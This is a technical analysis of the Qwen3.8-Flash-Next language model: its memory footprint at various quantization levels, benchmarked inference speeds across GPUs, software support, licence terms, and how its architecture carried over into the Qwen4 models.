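At 16 bits per parameter, the full model takes up 360 GB, more than the 288 GB on a single NVIDIA GB300 GPU. Qwen's FP8 version takes up 186 GB. Compressing the experts to 4 bits and moving the n-gram tables to ordinary memory reduces what the accelerator must hold to about 81 GB, which fits on a workstation card with 96 GB.

### The memory budget

The rows below follow from the parameter counts given earlier, in gigabytes:

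| Part | 16 bits | Qwen's FP8 version | NVIDIA's 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 241.6 | 120.8 | 68.0 |
| N-gram tables | 102.4 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| Rest of the main network | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Token prediction and vision | 6.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| **Total** | **360.0** | **185.5** | **132.7** |

The totals match the published sizes. vLLM's deployment guide lists 335.28 GiB for the 16-bit version and 172.78 GiB for FP8 (a GiB is about 1.07 GB). NVIDIA says its version is about 2.7 times smaller than the original. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-fp8*, by mbehr90, lists the routed experts at 241 GiB, but that figure is probably in gigabytes.

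The guides for vLLM and SGLang and the one from Unsloth, which makes compressed models, describe these minimum setups:

| Version | Hardware | Location of the n-gram tables |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | two GB300 GPUs | GPU |
| FP8 | one GB300 GPU | GPU |
| 4 bits | one RTX PRO 6000 (96 GB) | ordinary memory, at least 64 GB free |
| 4 bits | two DGX Sparks (128 GB each) | shared memory |
| 4 bits | one DGX Spark | SSD |
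| "1 bit" | any computer with about 75 GB of memory | ordinary memory |

On the DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop computer, the processor and GPU share one pool of memory, so moving the tables to ordinary memory would free no space. LMSYS instead keeps them in a file on the SSD, and the GPU reads the rows it needs from there.

On servers, moving the tables makes room for more users. In LMSYS's test on four H200 GPUs, it increased the space for stored context from 1.84 million to 3.28 million tokens.

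### Why generation is still fast

All the experts have to be in memory, but the accelerator reads only a few of them for each token. RadixArk's 4-bit version reads 9.95 GB per token, according to the maker of a variant of it. This is consistent with the parameter count, which gives 1.3 GB for the routed experts, 1.3 GB for the output matrix and 7.3 GB for everything else.

A DGX Spark can read 273 GB per second, so it can generate at most about 27 tokens per second if it reads only the experts each token uses. If it had to read every expert, the limit would be below 4. LMSYS measured 15.9 tokens per second on it with the tables on the SSD. An RTX PRO 6000 reads about 1,790 GB per second, which gives a limit of 180 tokens per second, and it reached 83. Both machines reached roughly half the speed their memory bandwidth allows.

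Multi-token prediction raises these speeds to 27.5 and 148 tokens per second. The gain is smaller on a busy machine; with 16 requests at once, the RTX card went only from 524 to 613 tokens per second. Drafting also works less well when the model is reasoning, which it does by default. On two Sparks, LMSYS measured about 2.5 tokens per drafting round during reasoning, compared with 3.5 to 3.7 for direct answers.

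### Measured speeds

The table gives total output across all requests. The results for the A800, an older NVIDIA GPU, come from *Qwen3.8 Flash Next AWQ*, and those for AMD's MI355X come from vLLM. The others come from LMSYS. All versions have 4-bit experts.

| Hardware | Prompt and answer length | Requests at once | Multi-token prediction | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × B200 | not given | 1 | yes | 540 |
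| 1 × RTX PRO 6000 | 1,024 + 256 | 1 | yes | 148 |
| 1 × RTX PRO 6000 | 1,024 + 256 | 64 | no | 861 |
| 1 × DGX Spark | not given | 1 | yes | 27.5 |
| 1 × DGX Spark | not given | 24 | no | 83 |
| 2 × DGX Spark | not given | 1 | yes | 47.4 |
| 2 × DGX Spark | not given | 96 | no | 253 |
| 4 × A800 | not given | 1 | not given | 154 |
| 4 × A800 | not given | 32 | not given | 1,829 |
| 1 × MI355X | 8,000 + 1,000 | 8 | not given | 751 |
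| 1 × MI355X | 8,000 + 1,000 | 32 | not given | 1,282 |
| 8 × MI355X | 8,000 + 1,000 | 8 | not given | 665 |
| 8 × MI355X | 8,000 + 1,000 | 32 | not given | 1,831 |

Eight MI355X GPUs were slower than one when handling eight requests. The model does so little arithmetic per token that communication between the GPUs took more time than sharing the work saved. Anyone with several large GPUs and few users may do better by running a separate copy of the model on each GPU.

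NVIDIA reports much higher speeds for its 72-GPU GB300 NVL72 rack, at over 16,000 tokens per second per GPU and over 200 per user. It doesn't state the numerical precision, batch size or context length, or whether the rack reached both speeds at once.

These tests provide little information about long contexts, but the A800 results are more useful for prompts. The first token arrived after 3.4 seconds with a prompt of 32,000 tokens, 6.9 seconds with 64,000 and 14.6 seconds with 131,000. The wait grew almost in proportion to prompt length, which suggests that attention accounted for only a small part of the wait. Two DGX Sparks took 35 to 42 seconds for a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

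Alibaba reports that Flash-Next has 8.6 times the prefill throughput of Qwen3.7-Plus, in a test where 90% of the million-token prompt was already cached. The server had to process only the remaining 100,000 tokens, but each one could attend to up to a million. This is realistic for agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. It also favours sparse attention, because comparing tokens makes up most of the older model's work in such a test. If Qwen3.7-Plus has 15 full-attention layers no larger than those of Flash-Next, it needs more than 20 times as much arithmetic per new token as Flash-Next, so the measured gain is well below the theoretical one. The test doesn't measure how much faster an agent finishes a task, since that also depends on decode.

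InferenceX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark, comes closer to this kind of use by replaying recorded agent sessions on complete serving systems. Its results for different chips aren't directly comparable because the H200 can't run the 4-bit version and uses FP8 weights, while the newer Blackwell GPUs use 4-bit weights. SemiAnalysis also replaces the text of the sessions with synthetic tokens. This would distort the success rate of drafts, so SemiAnalysis sets that rate from a separate measurement.

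### Which parts stay at higher precision

The experts are the obvious part to compress, since they take up two thirds of the download. In NVIDIA's 4-bit format, each weight is stored as one of 16 codes, and every 16 weights share a scaling factor, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per weight. This is a coarse approximation. When lesj0610 compared several compressed expert matrices with the originals, the relative error was about 9%.

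The benchmark scores barely changed at 4 bits. NVIDIA's 4-bit version scored higher than the FP8 version on five of nine tests and lower on four. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has agents work in a command line, the 4-bit version scored 82.9 and the FP8 version scored 83.3. mbehr90 found no clear difference between 16, 8 and 4 bits on 200 GSM8K questions, but nearly every version of the model solves those problems, so the test would detect only serious damage.

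Besides the Gated Residual's gate matrices, lesj0610 left other small parts at 16 bits because the harm from errors there could outweigh the memory saved. The indexer in Qwen Sparse Attention has only about 20 million parameters, and an error in its scores can make a layer attend to the wrong text. An error in the router can send a token to the wrong experts.

There is less agreement about the n-gram tables. lesj0610 kept them at 16 bits, arguing that compressing a lookup table risks accuracy without making the model faster. The resulting "4-bit" download is 186.4 GB, slightly larger than Qwen's FP8 version. Qwen stores the tables in 8 bits, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next FP6-INT8*, and NVIDIA copied them from Qwen. Since NVIDIA's scores held up, 8 bits are probably enough for most uses.

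Storing attention, Gated DeltaNet and the shared experts at lower precision improves speed more than it reduces size. These parts make up little of the download, but once the routed experts are at 4 bits, they account for most of the data read per token. The variant of RadixArk's version stores them in FP8, which reduces the data read per token from 9.95 to 6.13 GB. Its scores on GSM8K and a mathematics competition stayed the same.

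Compression below 4 bits is riskier. Unsloth labels its smallest version "1-bit", but that version keeps the n-gram tables at 4 bits, and the file size implies an average of nearly 3 bits for everything else. Unsloth reports a "top-1% accuracy" of 80% for it, which probably means that its most likely next token matches the full model's 80% of the time. Willison tried versions of 72.5 GB and 78.9 GB on a DGX Spark, using his usual test of drawing a pelican on a bicycle. His favorite drawing came from the larger version at the highest reasoning setting. He gave no speeds, and a few drawings aren't enough to measure how much ability the model lost through compression.

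### What the new layers demanded of the software

SGLang could run the model on the day of release. SGLang's developers had worked with Qwen, NVIDIA and AMD beforehand, and each new component needed its own code.

The Gated Residual was the most surprising source of delay. It adds little arithmetic, but every token passes through 96 reads and 96 writes, and a small batch leaves much of the GPU idle during each one. Faster code roughly halved the time per read, which raised the model's throughput by 7.6%. In a separate test, a similar improvement to the writes raised throughput by 5.5%. By a rough calculation, reads had taken about 14% of decode time and writes about 11%.

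Gated DeltaNet makes conversations harder to cache. A server can cut off a KV cache at any token and reuse everything before that point. A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps overwriting its memory, so the software has to save snapshots of that memory to return to an earlier point. It also needs extra copies of the memory to undo rejected draft tokens. By default, SGLang reserves five copies per request, or about 0.55 GiB, which can exceed the KV cache of a short chat. On the RTX PRO 6000, this limited the server to three requests at once with multi-token prediction and 12 without. LMSYS raised the limits to 16 and 64 by keeping fewer copies and storing them at 16 bits instead of 32.

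vLLM supported the model at first only in development builds. mbehr90 found that version 0.26.0 didn't recognise the architecture, and neither did version 5.15.1 of Transformers, the standard library for loading models. The model now runs in vLLM 0.30.0 or newer, SGLang 0.5.22 or newer and Transformers 5.16.

vLLM's support for the model still had restrictions after launch. The first version couldn't place different layers on different GPUs because of the n-gram tables. Qwen's FP8 weights come in blocks that vLLM can't divide among eight GPUs in the usual way, so each GPU has to hold whole experts. The developers configured the server for the full 262,144 tokens but didn't test any request of that length. Their guide now also covers Huawei's Ascend chips, with the n-gram tables in ordinary memory. Constantin sees the design as suited to Chinese developers, whose access to chips with large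 memory is limited by export controls.

Support came later in llama.cpp, the program most people use to run models on their own computers. *Qwen3.8 Flash Next APEX GGUF* warned users that they needed a modified copy because the developers hadn't yet accepted the necessary code. 0dev's *llama.cpp Merges Support for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next Model* reports that the developers have since added it to the main program.

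The model's dimensions also make it harder to compress. The more efficient compression formats in llama.cpp handle numbers in groups of 256, but a row of the n-gram tables has 160 numbers and an expert is 640 wide, neither of which is a multiple of 256. The software therefore uses less compact formats for some parts. In a 4-bit version of about 120 GB, the tables take 5 bits per number plus scaling factors. A separate branch of llama.cpp for Apple computers can leave the tables on the SSD.

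### Licence

The downloadable weights are under the Qwen Community License 1.0. Commercial use is possible in principle, since NVIDIA lists the same licence for its compressed version, which it describes as ready for commercial use. The main limit is probably a revenue threshold. Forkast reports a $50 million threshold, and no explicit geographic restrictions, in the licence of another Qwen3.8 model. If the same threshold applies to Flash-Next, companies above it may need a separate agreement. This would fit Alibaba's plan to charge the heaviest users of its open models. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model* compares that plan to Moonshot's revenue-sharing terms for Kimi K3.

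Constantin argues that the licence may not qualify for the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act. Article 53 exempts developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if the licence is "free and open-source" and allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, so publishing the weights isn't enough. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, for example, restrictions that begin at a certain number of users rule out the exemption. A revenue threshold would work in much the same way, so Constantin's argument is sound if Flash-Next's licence has one.

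The practical consequences would be limited. Alibaba would have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. In either case, it must publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The much stricter rules for models with "systemic risk" probably don't apply, because the Act presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ training operations. Flash-Next would be at about 4 × 10²³, based on the earlier rough estimate of 12 trillion training tokens.

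## How much of the design did Qwen4 keep?

Alibaba kept all the main components that it had previewed in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Both Qwen4 models released by early December 2026 combine linear and sparse attention and have four residual branches, n-gram tables at layer 2 and multi-token prediction. The clearest differences are in the smaller model, which has half as many experts per layer as Flash-Next and a native context four times as long.

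Alibaba released the flagship, Qwen4-Max, first, with a limited preview on 11 November and a general release on 16 November (TechNode, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window*, 2026). Its weights are closed, so outsiders know its design only from Alibaba's launch post, which Park (2026) describes in detail on the PyTorch Korea forum in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*. Closing the weights is a return to Alibaba's older practice, since Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model with open weights, although Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) presents it as a break with earlier Qwen flagships.

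Qwen4-35B-A3B followed on 4 December under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use without a revenue threshold. Anyone can download the files and check the model's structure in them.

Alibaba previewed Qwen4-Max only 11 weeks after releasing Flash-Next. Training a model with 2.4 trillion parameters takes so long that the team had probably settled the architecture before outsiders could try Flash-Next. The close match therefore shows that Flash-Next was an accurate guide to Qwen4's design, but it adds little evidence that each design choice was right.

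### The preview beside its successors

Choices marked "unconfirmed" may be the same as in Flash-Next or different:

| Design choice | Flash-Next | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba's description) | Qwen4-35B-A3B (open weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 125B, 6B active | 2.4T, 71B active | 35B, 3B active |
| Token mixing | 3 GDN : 1 QSA | kept | linear and sparse attention kept, ratio unconfirmed |
| QSA block size | 4 tokens | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
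| Tokens read by a QSA layer | about 2,048 | unconfirmed | probably kept |
| Residual branches | 4 | kept | kept |
| N-gram tables | 51B, at layer 2 | kept, 328B | kept, 20.5B |
| Routed experts per layer | 512 | unconfirmed | changed to 256 |
| Experts per token | 10 routed + 1 shared | unconfirmed | changed to 8 routed + 1 shared |
| Multi-token prediction | yes | kept | kept |
| Main optimizer | Muon | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
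| Context | 262,144 tokens, more with rescaling | 1 million tokens, unclear whether native | changed to 1,048,576 tokens, native |

TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports, citing the model card, that the small model mixes linear and sparse attention. The ratio of linear-attention layers to other attention layers is very likely still 3:1, as in the older Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 30 GDN layers and 10 attention layers according to *Qwen3.6 35B A3B W4A16*, the documentation of a compressed version.

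The 2,048-token figure comes from SnipVote's *Welcome Qwen 4* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the launch post on Hugging Face. This is weak evidence, although the number matches Flash-Next's. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't determine the block size, because 512 blocks of four tokens and 256 blocks of eight both contain 2,048 tokens.

The evidence that Qwen4 kept the Gated Residual (GR) is better. *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026) describes four "tracks" that run from layer to layer. Each track has its own gate for the n-gram lookup, and attention reads a learned mix of all four. Other designs with four branches would fit this description, but Alibaba names GR in its post about Qwen4-Max, so the tracks are almost certainly GR's branches.

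Open weights can't settle the question of Muon, because the optimizer isn't part of the finished network.

### Half as many experts

*Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B sends each token to 8 of its 256 routed experts and to one shared expert. That is one routed expert in 32, compared with about one in 51 in Flash-Next. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also had 256 experts with eight active, so Alibaba appears to have taken the expert layer of its existing 35B models and added the new components, without copying Flash-Next's sparser routing.

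Memory is a good reason for this choice, since a home computer has to hold every expert. The new model's token vector has 2,048 numbers, judging by its n-gram lookup. If it also has 40 layers, like its predecessor, and experts a quarter as wide as the vector, the routed experts contain

$$256 \times 3 \times 2{,}048 \times 512 \times 40 \approx 32 \text{ billion}$$

parameters, which fits the total of 35 billion. At 4.5 bits each, they take up 18 GB. With 512 experts of the same size they would take up 36 GB, too much for a graphics card with 24 GB, although the arithmetic in the experts would stay the same.

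The model card gives 3 billion active parameters, while Faisal gives 3.8 billion. The larger figure may include the input embedding and the output matrix. Each has about 0.5 billion parameters if the vocabulary is the same size as Flash-Next's.

### Why the lookup tables differ in size

Kellogg reports that the small model hashes each pair and each triple of tokens eight ways, just as Flash-Next does. It reads 16 rows of 128 numbers, which together form a vector of 2,048 numbers. If each hash function has *M* rows to choose from and the joined vector has length *d*, the tables contain

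$$N_{\text{table}} = M \times d$$

parameters. This makes it possible to work out *M* for each model. Alibaba hasn't given a vector length for Qwen4-Max in the launch details that Park reports, so the last row assumes the 8,192 numbers implied by the size and layer count of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B:

| Model | Vector length | Rows per hash function | Tables | Share of main network and tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
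| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 10 million | 20.5B | 37% |
| Flash-Next | 2,560 | 20 million | 51.2B | 29% |
| Qwen4-Max | 8,192 (assumed) | 40 million | 328B | 12% |

Each of the three published sizes matches a round number of rows, which suggests the assumption is right and that Alibaba kept the same lookup scheme at every scale.

The shares differ because the number of parameters in the experts grows with the square of the vector length, while the number in the tables grows only in proportion to it. If Alibaba had kept 20 million rows in the 35B model, the tables would have had 41 billion parameters, or 54% of the combined total for the tables and the main network. That is slightly above the limit of about half that Liu and colleagues recommend. Halving the number of rows kept the share well below that limit.

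Qwen4-Max instead has a table of 40 million rows, which is 161 times the vocabulary size if the vocabulary is unchanged. In Qwen's small test models, only the loss and the Chinese scores were still improving at that size. Guyot (2026) points out in *Qwen4-Max* that such a table takes up 656 GB at 16 bits per number.

### A lookup table on a home computer

Alibaba kept the table of 20.5 billion parameters, although the model is meant for home use. Dropping it would have made the download smaller but freed little memory, because the table can stay on the SSD in a separate file. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* lists an 8-bit version with a total size of 62.3 GB. The table accounts for 21.8 GB of that, and only the other 40.5 GB has to be in memory. Versions with about 4 bits per parameter need 20.5 to 24.7 GB for the weights, and a 3-bit version needs about 18 GB.

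The SSD is fast enough because the model uses only a small part of the table at a time. The 16 rows for one token take up 4 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. They are scattered across the file, and SSDs usually read at least 4 kilobytes at once, so the computer may have to read 64 kilobytes to get them. At 50 tokens per second, that is only about 3 megabytes per second. Long prompts require faster reading because the computer needs the rows for thousands of tokens almost at once, but it can read the rows for a repeated phrase once and keep common rows in memory.

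If Alibaba had used the same 20.5 billion parameters for more experts instead, a 4-bit version would need roughly 11.5 GB more memory and wouldn't fit on a 24 GB card.

Removing the table from the finished model would do serious damage, and not only to factual recall. When Cheng and colleagues switched off Engram's lookup, the model also lost 64% of its score on MATH and 38% on GSM8K, according to Kellogg's breakdown. These losses suggest that the table is far from fully separating obscure knowledge from a compact reasoning core, which is how Kellogg sees its role.

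The million-token context is harder to use at home, because sparse attention doesn't shrink the KV cache. If the model has 10 attention layers and each stores 2 kilobytes per token, as in Flash-Next, a full context takes up

$$1{,}048{,}576 \times 10 \times 2{,}048 \text{ bytes} \approx 21.5 \text{ GB}$$

at 16 bits per number. That is about as much as the 4-bit weights. A context of 32,000 tokens needs less than 0.7 GB, so many home users will run out of memory long before they reach the model's limit.

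The longer native context could still be the most useful change from Flash-Next, whose scores on the harder retrieval test fell sharply past 256K tokens. A native context of a million tokens implies that Alibaba trained the model to handle such positions without rescaling. The model may still not retrieve the right passage at that length, and the MRCR test would be a good way to check.

Multi-token prediction also remains useful on small machines. oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports that multi-token prediction made a 4-bit version generate text 22% faster on an Apple M5. LMSYS measured a 73% gain for Flash-Next on a DGX Spark, but the hardware and software were different, so the smaller gain doesn't mean the module has got worse. On one H200, the new model generated about 330 tokens per second for a single request with multi-token prediction.

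### What Alibaba says about the flagship

Qwen4-Max has the same 2.4 trillion parameters in its main network as Qwen3.8-Max but uses 71 billion per token instead of 95 billion. Qwen Sparse Attention doesn't explain this reduction, although iFeng's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026) mentions the two in the same sentence. Sparse attention doesn't reduce the number of parameters, and its indexer adds a few.

The reduction in active parameters must come from the experts or the token-mixing matrices. With the dimensions of Qwen3.8-Max, using five routed experts per token instead of ten would remove about 23 billion active parameters, almost exactly the difference. Narrower attention and GDN layers could also contribute. GR adds active parameters, so the rest of the network must have shrunk by more than 24 billion.

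The launch post also says that pretraining finished without a loss spike, which the Qwen team credits mainly to the architecture and better optimization. If so, Flash-Next's stability carried over to a model 19 times its size. This is valuable evidence, but it is Alibaba's own account of one run and doesn't separate the effect of GR from that of the optimizer.

The most relevant quality measure is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to predict one byte of text. Like the loss, it is lower for a better model, but it doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. Park reports that the Qwen4-Max base model improved on the Qwen3.8-Max base model by about 5–13% in four in-house test areas. The knowledge score fell 13.2%, from 0.560 to 0.486 bits per byte.

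One would expect a large gain on knowledge from adding 328 billion parameters of phrase tables. But the overall improvement is larger than one would predict from Qwen's controlled experiments. In those experiments, which used small models, GR lowered the loss by 1.7% and n-gram tables by 2.8%. Those figures may not hold for a much larger model or for other text, but the gap suggests that better data, longer training or a better optimizer also helped. Alibaba's published loss curve shows training progress only as a percentage, so it doesn't show how many tokens the model was trained on.

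### Fewer tokens per task

Alibaba emphasises that Qwen4-Max uses fewer tokens to complete tasks. On Work360, Alibaba's own benchmark of professional tasks, it used about 24% fewer tokens than Qwen3.8-Max at the highest reasoning setting and 35% fewer at the next one, for similar performance. *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (杨, 2026) reports reductions of 48% and 49% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

The architecture largely determines how much computation each token takes. Post-training has much more influence on how many tokens the model writes, because it teaches the model how long to reason, when to check its work and when to stop. The architecture can reduce that number indirectly, since a stronger base model may need fewer attempts. But Flash-Next has the same main components and was verbose in Artificial Analysis's tests.

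The fall in cost is even weaker evidence about the architecture. Alibaba says the average cost of a Work360 task fell 62%, from $4.43 to $1.67. At unchanged prices, using fewer tokens would reduce the cost by only 24–35%. Alibaba also cut its input price by 25% and its cached input price by 70%. A more efficient model makes such cuts easier to afford, but a company can also lower its prices to win customers.

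The small model is the best reason to be careful about crediting Qwen4's results to its design. Unsloth lists its DeepSWE 1.1 score as 61.8, compared with 58.7 for Flash-Next, which uses about twice as many parameters per token. iFeng's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports that, by Alibaba's figures, it also beats Qwen3.8-Flash on tests of code generation, medical reasoning and video understanding. The three-point lead on DeepSWE may not mean much, given how far Qwen's reported scores can shift between model cards. Still, a much smaller model with the same main components has at least caught up with Flash-Next on this test in just over three months, most likely because of better training.
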